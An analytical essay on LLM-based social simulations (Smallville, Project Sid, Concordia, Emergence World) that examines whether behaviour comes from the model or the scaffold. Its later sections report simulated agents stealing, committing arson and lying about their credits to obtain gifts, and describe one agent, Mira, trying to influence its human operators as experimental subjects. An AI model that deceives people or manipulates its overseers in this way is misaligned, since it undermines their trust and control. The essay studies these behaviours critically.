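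It would be unfair to call this a failure by Park and colleagues. They wanted to build believable characters, a goal with a long history in games and animation, so they chose believability as the outcome of their controlled experiment. They call their measurements of the town descriptive. A game designer doesn't particularly need to know whether Isabella's hospitality comes from the network's weights or from her memory stream. Money and time were also obstacles, since simulating twenty-five characters for two simulated days cost thousands of dollars and took several days of real time.

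The interviews showed that components of the architecture had causal effects on believability. The two-day run could not show such effects, because it had nothing to compare the full architecture with. "Generative Agents" therefore goes too far when its list of contributions credits both evaluations with establishing "causal effects of the importance of components of the architecture".

Later research often makes the same inference from believable characters to a trustworthy town. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 studies that simulate societies with language models and found that 22 used subjective judgements, such as believability, as their only primary form of validation. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes the mistake as a confusion of levels, in which researchers treat evidence that single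 agents behave convincingly as evidence about the whole simulation. Interviews are weak evidence even about single agents. As *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out, a rater may reward a good story whether or not the agent's behaviour follows from its supposed preferences and constraints. Researchers still kept using the interviews, sometimes in a reduced form. In *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues reused the questions to evaluate a cheaper scaffold but left out the human raters.

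### What later versions of the party add

The party was repeatable. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, ran it three more times and got eight, six and eight guests. Shortly before it began, thirteen, twelve and thirteen characters knew about it. Five characters, including Klaus and Maria, came every time, which suggests that something constant across the runs (the seeds, the map, the model or the prompts) strongly influenced who would attend.

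Choi and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and also changed the scaffold, so the higher attendance could come from either. They changed the scaffold partly because, in their experience, the original software frequently fell back on hard-coded actions, such as visiting the park, when the model returned an unusable answer. An observer could easily have mistaken such a visit for a character's choice. They also found the yes-or-no prompt for starting a conversation "overly sensitive to minor variations" and replaced it with a score from 0 to 10 that the software converts into a probability. Everything that spreads by word of mouth in Smallville depends on the decision to start a conversation, which the original ablation did not test.

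In a second set of runs, the characters read a news story about swine flu on the evening before the party. Isabella postponed the party in two of the three runs, and only one or two characters came to the cafe during its original hours. On average, 10.7 characters still knew about the party, compared with 12.7 in the runs without the story. With a story about diabetes, attendance stayed at seven. So characters can hear about the party and not go, and a scaffold or a model might affect awareness without affecting attendance, or the reverse. The prompt with the news story was leading, because it added that some neighbours had seemed unwell lately and asked how the news might affect social interactions.

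A much simpler simulation also came close to Smallville's headline numbers. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced the characters with two rules and used no memory stream, reflections or daily plans. One rule set the chance that somebody who knew about the party would tell an acquaintance, and the other set the chance that they would attend. Itkin fitted both rules to answers from DeepSeek, another language model, and simulated the news spreading through an invented network of twenty-five people over two days. When each person had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 people heard about the party and 4.5 attended, compared with twelve and five in Smallville.

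This makes "twelve heard and five came" weak evidence for any particular account of how the characters work, but it does not show that Smallville's memory software was superfluous. Itkin did not have the real network of contacts, and his results depended heavily on the one he assumed. The news reached about seven people when each had four acquaintances and about nineteen when each had ten. Park and colleagues report densities that imply about four acquaintances per character at the start and nearly eighteen at the end, a range wide enough to fit almost any result. When Itkin let everybody talk to everybody, all twenty-five heard about the party, so the pattern of contacts limited the spread in his version. In Smallville, the researchers wrote the first set of contacts by hand.

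The model can also make such an event fail. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) describes a similar event, a coffee tasting Isabella is due to host at her cafe on 14 February. Before the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further for this kind of simulation), Isabella invited nobody, another character spread the wrong details, and no one came. After fine-tuning, she told people about the tasting, they passed it on, and the event took place. The paper presents this as an illustration, not statistical evidence, but in this example a host with an event to organise and a town full of potential guests were not enough to produce a gathering with the untuned model.

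## What happens when the scaffold changes and the model stays the same?

Park and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold only from characters who were answering interview questions. Other researchers have removed parts from agents that were still living together, or have given many designers the same model and compared the scaffolds they wrote. Runs with the same model but different scaffolds can differ in what the agents do (they take up separate trades instead of all doing the same work), in how often they do it, or only in how coherently they do it (they attempt the same things but contradict themselves along the way).

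### Project Sid without its social modules

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put groups of up to about a thousand agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. The researchers, who worked at a company called Altera, used GPT-4o, so their results are now dated. A current model might infer from raw conversation what a 2024 model needed a separate module to detect.

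The Smallville scaffold calls the model one step at a time. Altera's scaffold, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), runs ten modules at once. Each module reads and updates a shared record of the agent's state. Small networks that are not language models handle quick reflexes, while slower modules set goals or keep track of other agents.

When modules run in parallel, an agent's speech can contradict its actions. If Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, for example, the module that writes her speech may produce "Sure thing!" while the module that picks her actions sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a tool he does not have. PIANO addresses this with a *cognitive controller*, which receives a filtered part of the shared record, makes one high-level decision and passes it to the other modules, so that speech and action follow from the same choice. The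 designers set the filter, and Ahn and colleagues remark that always letting social information through could make agents highly sociable, so sociability is partly a setting of the scaffold.

The social module writes summaries of the other agents, including how they seem to feel. To test it, Ahn and colleagues let fifty agents with different personalities live together for more than four hours. A language model then scored each agent's likeability twice, once from its written traits and once from other agents' summaries of it. Among agents whom at least five others knew, each extra point on the first score went with an extra 0.37 points on the second. Without the module, the increase was 0.16 points, and the correlation between the scores fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the module was necessary for long-term relationships to develop. The results support the weaker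 claim that it helps agents judge one another, since agents without it could still tell pleasant neighbours from unpleasant ones.

The effect on roles was more dramatic, because the division of labour disappeared without the social module. Thirty agents with identical traits and the same goal, to survive and build an efficient village, spent twenty minutes together. Every five to ten seconds the scaffold prompted the model to write a subgoal for each agent, and GPT-4o later inferred the agents' occupations from these subgoals. With the social module, the village had farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths, and most agents stuck to one occupation. Without it, agents drifted between occupations and resembled one another.

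This result is also roughly what one should expect from thirty copies of the same prompt. If the agents share a description and a goal and know nothing about each other, little in the prompt would lead the model to make one a guard and another a farmer. The social module adds a summary of what the other agents are doing, from which the model can infer that the village has enough farmers. The idea that a village needs guards presumably came from the model's training.

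The persistence of the roles is harder to credit to either. The subgoal prompt includes the instruction "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one", with another exception for a subgoal that has been accomplished. Ahn and colleagues do not explain whether the agents without the social module also received this instruction. If they did, it was not enough to keep them in one occupation. If they didn't, the ablation removed both the instruction to persist and the information about other agents, so we can't tell which mattered.

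A much smaller change to the scaffold determined which occupations appeared. Ahn and colleagues kept the modules the same but rewrote the shared goal, so that one village aimed to create a military society and another an artistic one. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military village, while curators and collectors appeared only in the artistic one.

### Taxes and the Flying Spaghetti Monster

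*Project Sid* comes closest to an ablation on the spread of ideas in an experiment on taxes. Twenty-five agents lived under a constitution that required them to deposit 20 per cent of their belongings in a community chest at regular intervals. Three more agents campaigned for either lower or higher taxes. An election-manager agent turned everyone's comments into amendments, the agents voted, and a revised constitution took effect halfway through the run.

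With the full scaffold, payments fell after an anti-tax campaign and rose after a pro-tax one. In one anti-tax run, the new tax rate was between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments dropped from 20 to 9 per cent. When Ahn and colleagues froze the constitution, payments stayed level, so the campaigners affected payments by changing the law, not simply by talking their neighbours out of paying. With a reduced scaffold, payments rose after the vote whichever side had campaigned.

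Ahn and colleagues read this as evidence that particular modules are necessary for influence to spread. They ran each condition four times, more than most town experiments do, but the reduced scaffold lacked several modules at once. In one passage they list the missing ones as the social, goal and grounding modules. In another they write that only memory, skill execution and the cognitive controller remained. Taken literally, the second description leaves out the module for talking, without which campaigners would have trouble persuading anyone. The experiment therefore shows that the full set of modules made a difference, but not which of them did.

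The project's most memorable result, the spread of a religion, comes from a single run with 500 agents and has no ablation. Ahn and colleagues made twenty of the agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion with a Flying Spaghetti Monster as its god, and gave them traits such as "You cannot help but continue to invite others". They counted an agent as a direct convert once it had used the word "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that made fun of the Spaghetti Monster would also have counted. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, but it could not have fallen, because agents stayed in the count whatever they said later. The run shows that a topic can spread between simulated towns when twenty agents keep raising it, but not how much the social module helped.

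### Enabling and prescribing components

These experiments combine two kinds of component. An *enabling* component gives an agent information or an ability but leaves open how the agent uses it. A *prescribing* component specifies the behaviour the experiment will count, perhaps as an instruction, a goal or a step in the program.

A rough test is whether the component would be just as useful for the opposite behaviour. A memory of yesterday's conversation helps an agent keep a promise or hold a grudge equally well. A summary of the neighbours' occupations could lead an agent to fill a gap or copy the majority. But the instruction to keep the same subgoal encourages only persistence, and the priests' traits encourage only preaching. The answer depends on the outcome in question. The goal of a military society prescribes the village's theme but not who becomes the scout.

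The test matters most when the outcome is a social norm, a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren et al., 2024) proposed a scaffold with modules for creating, spreading and obeying norms. With such a scaffold, the claim that norms emerged could mean several things, some much more surprising than others.

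In an invented case, ten agents with modules of this sort end up not smoking in the cafe. In the weakest sense, a norm "emerged" if the town has any norm at all by the end. The software is designed to create norms, spread them and feed them into the agents' decisions, so a town without any would suggest a malfunction. Getting a norm would still show that the model can use the modules, which a weak model might fail to do, and that may be enough for someone who only wants orderly agents.

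To say that the agents arrived at this particular norm by themselves is a bolder claim, because a single agent might have produced the same smoking rule. Nobody wrote the rule into the scaffold, but the model's training text describes many cafes where people don't smoke. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that in open-ended simulations generally, it is hard to separate patterns that arise between agents from behaviour that the model retrieves from its training.

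The claim would be most interesting if the agents began with conflicting rules and settled on one, and if different runs settled on different ones, because interaction would then have helped determine the outcome. As one control, researchers could remove only the module for obeying norms and see whether agents still follow the rule when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. As another, they could keep the spreading module but have it carry soup recipes. If recipes reached as many agents as the smoking rule did, the rule's spread would reflect how the spreading module works and reveal very little about norms.

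### Is memory only what any capable agent needs?

Someone who thinks the scaffold merely lets the model's dispositions show could reply to all of these ablations that any capable agent needs to remember things and know what is going on around it. Taking that away breaks the agent, and the broken agent's behaviour doesn't show where the working agent's behaviour came from. Similarly, patients with severe amnesia may forget to send birthday presents, but this doesn't show that a person's generosity resides in the hippocampus.

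The reply that a scaffold component only supplies what any agent needs is fairly convincing for memory, which Mou and colleagues describe as a way to keep an agent consistent and work around the limited context window. It is much less convincing for a norm module. An agent can be capable and still ignore every norm in town, so a module that makes it comply adds more than any agent needs.

Even for memory, though, the reply applies only to whether an agent has one. Designers also decide how far back the memory reaches and which records are retrieved first, and neither choice has a neutral setting.

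*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) varied the memory length of agents that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or defect. With no record of past interactions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated reasons for its choices were mostly about trust and building relationships. With a longer record, they were increasingly about past defections and the danger of exploitation. A list of earlier moves passes the test for an enabling component, since it can support gratitude as easily as revenge, yet lengthening it changed the kind of reasoning. Agents with long memories may have had more defections around them to describe, so the researchers repeated their analysis of the wording on the first 30 of 500 time steps, before cooperation levels had settled. The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the choices.

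A designer can bias a memory more openly. The classroom exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* is set in a cafe with a moody manager, Bernard, and two baristas with matching personalities, Dolores and Maeve. Only Dolores gets a retrieval formula that favours unpleasant memories. If Bernard's criticism and a customer's compliment are equally strong, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the criticism gains 1.2 points and the compliment 0.8. The compliment then needs a lead of 0.4 in recency, importance and relevance combined to score the same. The emotional term in the formula does not prescribe any action, but it still fails the test because it could not be used to make Dolores dwell on compliments.

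The textbook gives no figures for the effect and describes the mechanism in two different ways. In one passage, the scaffold gives negative memories higher importance ratings when it stores them, but in the formula it adds the extra points only at retrieval. The difference matters because higher importance ratings would also bring Dolores to the threshold for reflection sooner, so she would draw general conclusions from her bad days more often. Putting both baristas in one cafe also blurs the comparison between them, because Maeve works next to Dolores and any sourness in Dolores affects Maeve's day too. Separate runs with the same Bernard would give a cleaner comparison.

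Measured effects of memory settings can be quite small. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* includes a test in a Smallville-style scaffold that replaces only the component that rates how important each memory is, and keeps the same model for everything else. The researchers had reason to suspect that component, because their human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's choice among three candidate ratings only 29.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than chance. After they put in an improved rater, two other language models scored the agents' behaviour at ten social events on five-point scales. One of these judges, DeepSeek-v3.2, was also among the models tested. The table gives the change in each score.

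| Model | Right place | Right time | Fits the role | Meets requirements | Quality of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.11 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

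These shifts are modest, since fine-tuning a model inside the same scaffold raised some scores by more than a full point. They rest on three runs per event, so many of the individual entries could be noise. The scores mostly measure coherence, meaning whether agents turn up in the right place at the right time and behave in character. In the invented example of the painter, changing one importance rating decided whether he thought of the party at all. Such reversals either seldom happened in the actual runs or cancelled out when scores were averaged over whole events. With the new rater, DeepSeek-v3.2, the only model in the table from after 2024, gained on all five measures and GPT-4o lost on four, so whether the new rater is better or worse seems to depend on the model.

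### One model and many scaffolds

An ablation compares a scaffold with a version that has parts removed, whereas a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 compared scaffolds that different teams had each built to do well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results. The contest used Concordia, a platform for text-based simulations in which a program called the game master determines what happens when agents try to act. Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored the contest.

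The organisers define an agent's behaviour as LLM(*f*(*o*)), where *o* is what the agent observes, *f* is the scaffold that processes it, and LLM is the model, which the scaffold may call more than once. Entrants submitted only *f*. Every entry ran on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, small even for 2024, partly to keep costs down and partly so that no team could win by paying for a better model.

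The scenarios were *mixed-motive*, meaning the agents' interests only partly overlapped. Friends had to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. A fifth setting imitated a reality show with games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on fourteen unseen ones. Copies of a team's agent made up most of the population in some of these, while in others the agent was a newcomer among agents with their own habits.

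Twenty-five teams took part. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. Scores varied widely by scenario, and the average in one was close to 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline that the organisers call the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well or significantly worse. Several participants had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Their scaffolds were evidently fitted to those scenarios in ways that did not help in new ones.

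Persuasion separated the leading entries from the baseline, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues inferred these abilities from patterns in the scores. Before the contest, they had labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to need, and they credited an agent with persuasion if it did well in the scenarios labelled for it. The contest is evidence that scaffolds affect how much cooperation the same model achieves, but because whole scaffolds differed between entries, the results don't show which component was responsible.

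It also shows that agents do not always follow the strategy their scaffold prescribes. The organisers used a language model to summarise each team's programmed strategy and check the logs for it. Agents sometimes got distracted, made selfish choices or lost track of the goal, which the organisers often attribute to Gemma. Entries that performed well across scenarios also behaved more consistently. A stronger model might follow the same scaffolds more faithfully, which would probably change the ranking.

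### Strategy modules and personalities

An experiment from the University of Pennsylvania suggests that a few adjectives can matter more than extra modules. *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, extended the Smallville design to play a version of the television show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote one another out until two remain and a jury of eliminated players picks the winner. The experiment used GPT-4, so its result is also dated. One new module set goals each round and scored progress towards them. Another stored impressions of the other players, including guesses about what they were thinking.

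Eight agents played in each game: two with both modules, two with only goals, two with only impressions and two with neither. All eight kept their memory, reflections and personas. The researchers excluded players eliminated in the first round, when votes are close to random. Among the remaining players, the four versions finished in similar positions over 23 games (p = 0.48), though 23 games could easily be too few to detect a small advantage. Agents with the modules did choose a wider variety of actions and explore more.

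The researchers next gave all players both modules and varied only their personalities, making three charismatic and three aloof. A charismatic player won 82 per cent of 17 games, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The charismatic players' average finishing position was 2.8, against 4.2 for the aloof ones. A personality in this scaffold is a set of scores on scales such as passive to assertive, which a language model turns into adjectives for the prompt. The comparison between personas and modules is not quite fair, because the researchers chose two extreme personalities, while the modules were modest additions to agents that could already remember and reflect.

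The adjectives' effect on the games also depended on the model. Every player, voter and juror was a copy of GPT-4, so describing a player as "charismatic" could help only if GPT-4 wrote more appealing dialogue after reading that word and, in the role of a rival or juror, voted for the player because of that dialogue.

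## What happens when the model changes and the scaffold stays the same?

The *Survivor* games used GPT-4 in every role, so they could not show whether another model would have rewarded charisma in the same way. In the spring of 2026, Akkil and colleagues varied the model in Emergence World, a simulated town from the New York company Emergence AI. They ran five copies of the town with the same scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each ran the inhabitants of one copy, and the fifth copy mixed all four models.

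### One town in five copies

Each copy had ten inhabitants with the same names, roles and starting resources. They could visit more than 40 locations, such as a library, a police station and a town hall, and they could read live news and search the internet. Akkil and colleagues call each 15-day run real-time in one passage and simulated in another. Both descriptions fit a town clock that runs at ordinary speed. The published daily counts also cover consecutive calendar dates, from 29 March to 14 April, although that is 17 days rather than 15.

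Emergence World's scaffold keeps three kinds of memory for each agent. An episodic memory automatically records events, actions and dialogue. A diary holds summaries that the agent occasionally writes for itself. A relationship memory describes the agent's relationship with each of the others, including a label the agent picks from a list of twenty, such as collaborator, rival, best friend or romantic partner. In Smallville, only the code could start a search of a character's memory. Agents in Emergence World can also call a search tool, so a model that seldom uses the tool will work with fewer of its own memories.

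An agent can act only by calling tools, one at a time, and the software discards any other text the agent writes. Of the more than 120 tools, about 30 are always available, including those for walking, sending messages and writing in the diary. About 40 more, including hugging and punching, appear when the agent's recent reasoning suggests a use for them. The rest depend on circumstances. For example, the software lets an agent vote only at the town hall, whatever the model writes.

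An agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them. A theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten.

Any agent can propose a law at the town hall. It passes once 70 per cent of all agents support it, and an administrator program then carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution, adding a tool or deleting an agent.

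Agents can find the rules in three places. The prompt contains brief warnings that violence is criminal and that theft is illegal and risky. The tool descriptions for punching, theft and arson also identify these as crimes. Finally, the prompt refers to a constitution, which agents can read at the town hall. Akkil and colleagues also list deception and hoarding among the explicit prohibitions, but the constitution's five original articles, which they print in full, ban neither. Elsewhere they count deception among the acts that break no explicit rule.

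### Survival, crime and votes

A *crime* in the table is a successful punch, theft or arson attack. The crime totals come from a post by Akkil and colleagues on the company's website, and most of the other figures come from their paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Crimes per 100 actions | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 0 | 332, of which 98% in favour | 32 |
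| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5.3 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0 (after about four days) | 183 | 4.6 | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within seven days) | 2 | 0.4 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | – | The most, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

Each row describes one representative run. Akkil and colleagues ran every set-up several times and report that each town's general character stayed the same while the numbers varied. They do not report by how much, so it is hard to tell how surprising a difference of, for example, a hundred crimes would be.

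Gemini's town and Grok's both had about 46 crimes a day, and their rates per action were also similar. Gemini's total was nearly four times as high because its town lasted nearly four times as long. All ten Gemini agents survived, so crime alone does not explain why every Grok agent died.

GPT-5-mini's agents did so little that their low crime total isn't evidence of a peaceful disposition. If the rate in the table refers to the same two crimes, the ten agents took only about 500 actions in total before they died. A single agent in Claude's town, Kade, took 1,826. Akkil and colleagues explain in their post that the GPT-5-mini agents failed to do what they needed to survive.

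Akkil and colleagues place Claude's 98 per cent approval rate in a "rubber-stamp" band, but the voting rule probably inflates the figure. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal passes automatically once six other agents vote for it, and agents who would have opposed it may never get to vote. Proposals received 5.7 votes on average, which is about what this rule would produce. Still, every agent's prompt included an instruction not to vote for everything, and Gemini's agents disagreed far more often under the same rule.

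Claude's town also had the most confirmed lying. Typically, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down without a gift, when the town's ledger showed it had unspent credits. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible lies and checked the flags against the ledger. They confirmed 18 lies of this type in Claude's town, seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. Each message is counted separately, so one lie to five neighbours counts five times. All of Claude's flagged messages, including eleven from two openly declared experiments with false claims, came from about six episodes. Even so, ranking the models by honesty would give quite a different order from ranking them by violence.

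The verbal labels are less precise than the numbers. Akkil and colleagues classified the towns by hand and defined "collapse" as fewer than half of the original agents still running. Three of the five towns meet that definition, but they applied the label only to Grok's. They called GPT-5-mini's town dysfunctional, although they defined that category as requiring an intact population.

### Is the crime attributable to the model?

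Akkil and colleagues write that when a town has a high crime count under identical rules, its tendency to coercion is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". There is good evidence for this. Every town had the same map, roles, tools and rules, yet one had no crimes and another had 683. The towns also kept their general character when the researchers ran them again, so the difference is less likely to be an accident of a single run.

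The model can change how an agent acts on the same role description, as two agents called Flora show. In every town, Flora's role description includes a call for taxes, penalties and an economy that punishes inaction. On the first day in Claude's town, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, six others voted for it, and it became law. On the first day in Grok's town, Flora threatened an agent called Anchor with the words "Stagnant pitches cost us all—tax evaders pay first" and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later.

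The prompt and settings also varied with the model. The prompt named each agent's model in the sentence "Your brain is powered by [model name]". Each model ran at its supplier's default settings, and Grok ran in a version without extended reasoning. These differences may not matter, but a model whose training data included a lot about Grok's reputation might behave in line with it when identified as Grok. Leaving out the name would have been an easy precaution.

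A bigger problem is that a difference between models under one scaffold might reverse under another, as in the invented attendance figures for two models and two scaffolds. The shared scaffold can also be part of why there was any crime at all. If two people eat the same peanut biscuit and only one gets a rash, the difference is in the people, but there would have been no rash without the peanuts.

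Emergence World's scaffold nudged agents toward violence and crime. Punching, theft and arson each take a single tool call, whereas Smallville had no ready-made commands for them. The prompt also tells agents to maintain their "influence" and recommends getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts, or asserting social dominance through punching, intimidating, kissing, flirting or hugging. The next sentence warns that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which seems to give the agent a role to play.

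Some of the roles can also encourage bad behavior. Anchor's title is conflict mediator, but the role description calls for manufacturing conflict, including by physical confrontation. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, gets the advice "Take what you can". In the published excerpt from Grok's town, the violence starts when Blackbox punches Anchor and Anchor hits back.

A punch could therefore come from a model's aggressiveness, its readiness to play a role, or the way it handles a prompt that recommends punching in one sentence and forbids it in the next. The crime count does not distinguish between these explanations, but running the same models without the influence reward, or with blander roles, would help.

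The totals may also exaggerate differences between models, because crimes provoke more crimes. Suppose that each crime leads on average to *r* further crimes in retaliation, where *r* is less than 1. If agents commit *n* unprovoked crimes, the total *N* is

$$N = n + nr + nr^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

Suppose a hypothetical town has ten unprovoked crimes, and every crime, including a retaliation, can provoke another. If agents retaliate half the time, the town ends up with 20 crimes on average, and if they retaliate nine times out of ten, it ends up with 100. The retaliation rate less than doubles, but the number of crimes grows fivefold. Akkil and colleagues describe chains of retaliation in Grok's town and report that small differences on the first day grew into large ones. Because the agents keep reacting to one another, a town of ten agents is closer to one observation than to ten.

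The scaffold may also have suited some models better than others. An agent has to find the right tools in a large and changing menu, travel to where those tools can be used, and keep enough credits to recharge. Only 21 per cent of the standard tools had three or more users in GPT-5-mini's town, compared with 73 per cent in Claude's and 77 per cent in Gemini's. With a shorter menu and free energy, GPT-5-mini's agents might have lived long enough to pass laws or commit crimes. Claude may also have had an advantage because Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, with the smaller Haiku below it, although Akkil and colleagues describe the models as matched by cost tier.

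### The same models in mixed company

The mixed town allows a fairer comparison in one respect, because agents on all four models had the same neighbours. Two of its ten agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. The table gives crimes per 100 actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
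| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

Gemini's agents committed crimes at about a hundred times the rate of Claude's while living in the same place at the same time, which supports a real difference between the models. But Grok's agents committed crimes there at only about a tenth of the rate they had in their own town, which is hard to explain if the model has a fixed level of criminality.

Akkil and colleagues call this kind of change *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on what the surrounding population does. They suggest that a law-abiding majority held the Grok agents back. A few paragraphs later, they describe the Claude agents in the same town as exposed to a majority with many violations. The first description fits better, because two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown by agent. (The company's post gives 352 crimes for this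 town, and the paper does not reconcile the two numbers.)

The assignment of roles, rather than social influence, may also explain part of Grok's improvement. Grok ran all ten agents in its own town but only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the mixed one. Anchor and Flora, who took part in the early fights in Grok's town, ran on Gemini in the mixed town, so Grok's results there leave out some of the most provocative roles.

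Roles could matter a great deal, since the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had very different crime rates. Flora committed 7.8 crimes per 100 actions, Mira 3.1 and Anchor 0.6. Akkil and colleagues argue that crime depends on the model and not the role, because Kade, a risk researcher, had a rate of 0.07 on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6 on Grok in Grok's town. But the model can't explain the thirteenfold gap between Flora and Anchor, because both ran on Gemini. The gap may come from their roles or from what happened to them during the experiment. Rotating the four models through the ten roles in repeated runs would help separate these influences.

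The shape of the mixed town's crime curve, which rose steeply and then levelled off, is also evidence for drift. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had become saturated or that the population had developed some restraint. In their post, they give a simpler reason: the curve flattened when seven of the agents died.

### Mira and Flora

The experiment's most famous episode involves Mira and Flora. Akkil and colleagues write in their post that Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal after governance and relationships had broken down. They quote her diary, where she called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". They do not name the town, and the agents' names don't identify it because all five towns had a Mira and a Flora.

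Press accounts disagree about which town the couple lived in. According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, the company said the romance and the removal vote took place in the mixed town, and Mira voted to remove her partner as well as herself. The Romanian news report *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* places the couple in Gemini's town.

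Among the paper's representative runs, only the mixed town fits the case of the agent who was voted out. According to the survival figures, Gemini's and Claude's towns ended with all ten original agents alive, so nobody could have been voted out there. GPT-5-mini's agents never voted. Grok's town lasted only about four days, and Akkil and colleagues say the case surfaced after weeks of operation. In the mixed town, Mira and Flora both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which may explain the confusion, since an account of two Gemini agents there could easily become an account of Gemini's town.

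The scaffold already contained many elements of this story. It offered "romantic partner" as a relationship label and included tools for flirting and kissing. The prompt urged agents, partly in capital letters, to hug, kiss and flirt, on the grounds that physical interactions are more memorable than words. The town hall could remove agents by vote. Nobody instructed these two agents to become a couple, commit arson together or vote for their own removal, and the model's training data presumably contains many stories of doomed lovers. But the run is weak evidence that Gemini 3 Flash would tend towards romance without those prompts and tools.

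The same caution applies to Mira's experiments on people. In their post, Akkil and colleagues report that she began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether billboard posts could influence them. They present this as something they had not explicitly programmed, which is true of the choice of subjects. However, Mira's role description includes instructions to run social experiments, spread strategic information and build a model of behaviour good enough to "engineer specific outcomes".

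### Kade's revenge

The case for drift in Claude rests on a single episode. Kade committed no crimes in Claude's town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, and on the tenth day Kade threatened Flora once and stole Flora's credits twice. These were the Claude agents' only violations in 8,168 actions. (The breakdown by agent evidently counts the threat as a crime, although the paper's definition covers only punches, theft and arson.)

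The drop in Kade's violations could easily be chance. Kade committed three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. At that rate, we would expect 1.3 in the 1,826 actions Kade took in Claude's town, and would see none about a quarter of the time. The events themselves are more persuasive than the rates, because Kade's threat to Flora mentioned the burned buildings, and without an arsonist Kade would not have had that reason to retaliate.

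It is less clear that Kade had picked up bad habits from the neighbours, as Akkil and colleagues suggest. A model could have a stable disposition to behave well until somebody burns down its house. That disposition would show in the mixed town but not in Claude's town, where nobody committed arson. The mixed town is therefore evidence against the idea that each model commits a fixed amount of crime regardless of circumstances, but not against the idea that models have stable dispositions that depend on circumstances. To distinguish learned bad habits from retaliation, one could test whether Claude agents start to steal from harmless strangers after living among thieves.

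Agents running on Claude told none of the twelve confirmed lies in the mixed town, although there were eighteen in the Claude-only town. On this evidence, mixed company made Claude's agents slightly more aggressive but also more honest. The mixed town had only two such agents, however, so the improvement in honesty could be due to their roles or to chance.

### The deployed system as the unit of analysis

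Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety analysis should look at the deployed system, meaning the agents, their environment and the feedback between them, rather than the model in isolation. This conclusion fits the mixed town better than it fits their reading of the crime count, because if conduct depends on the whole system, a count from one system cannot be attributed to the model alone. Their experiment supports the conclusion only for the effect of the population, because they varied which agents lived together but not the scaffold.

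They also recommend software that makes harmful actions impossible, in addition to prompts that forbid them. Gemini's town had 111 arson attacks, according to Verdict. Deleting the arson tool would have prevented all of them without any change to the model, although the agents might then have punched each other more. Emergence AI has a commercial interest in this argument because it builds agent systems for businesses. Its co-founder Satya Nitta has used the study to call for safety layers based on formal verification, in which mathematical proofs guarantee what a program can do. According to a late September 2026 headline in *Emergence coverage*, the company's own list of press articles, Emergence AI is selling "neuroformal AI" to chipmakers.

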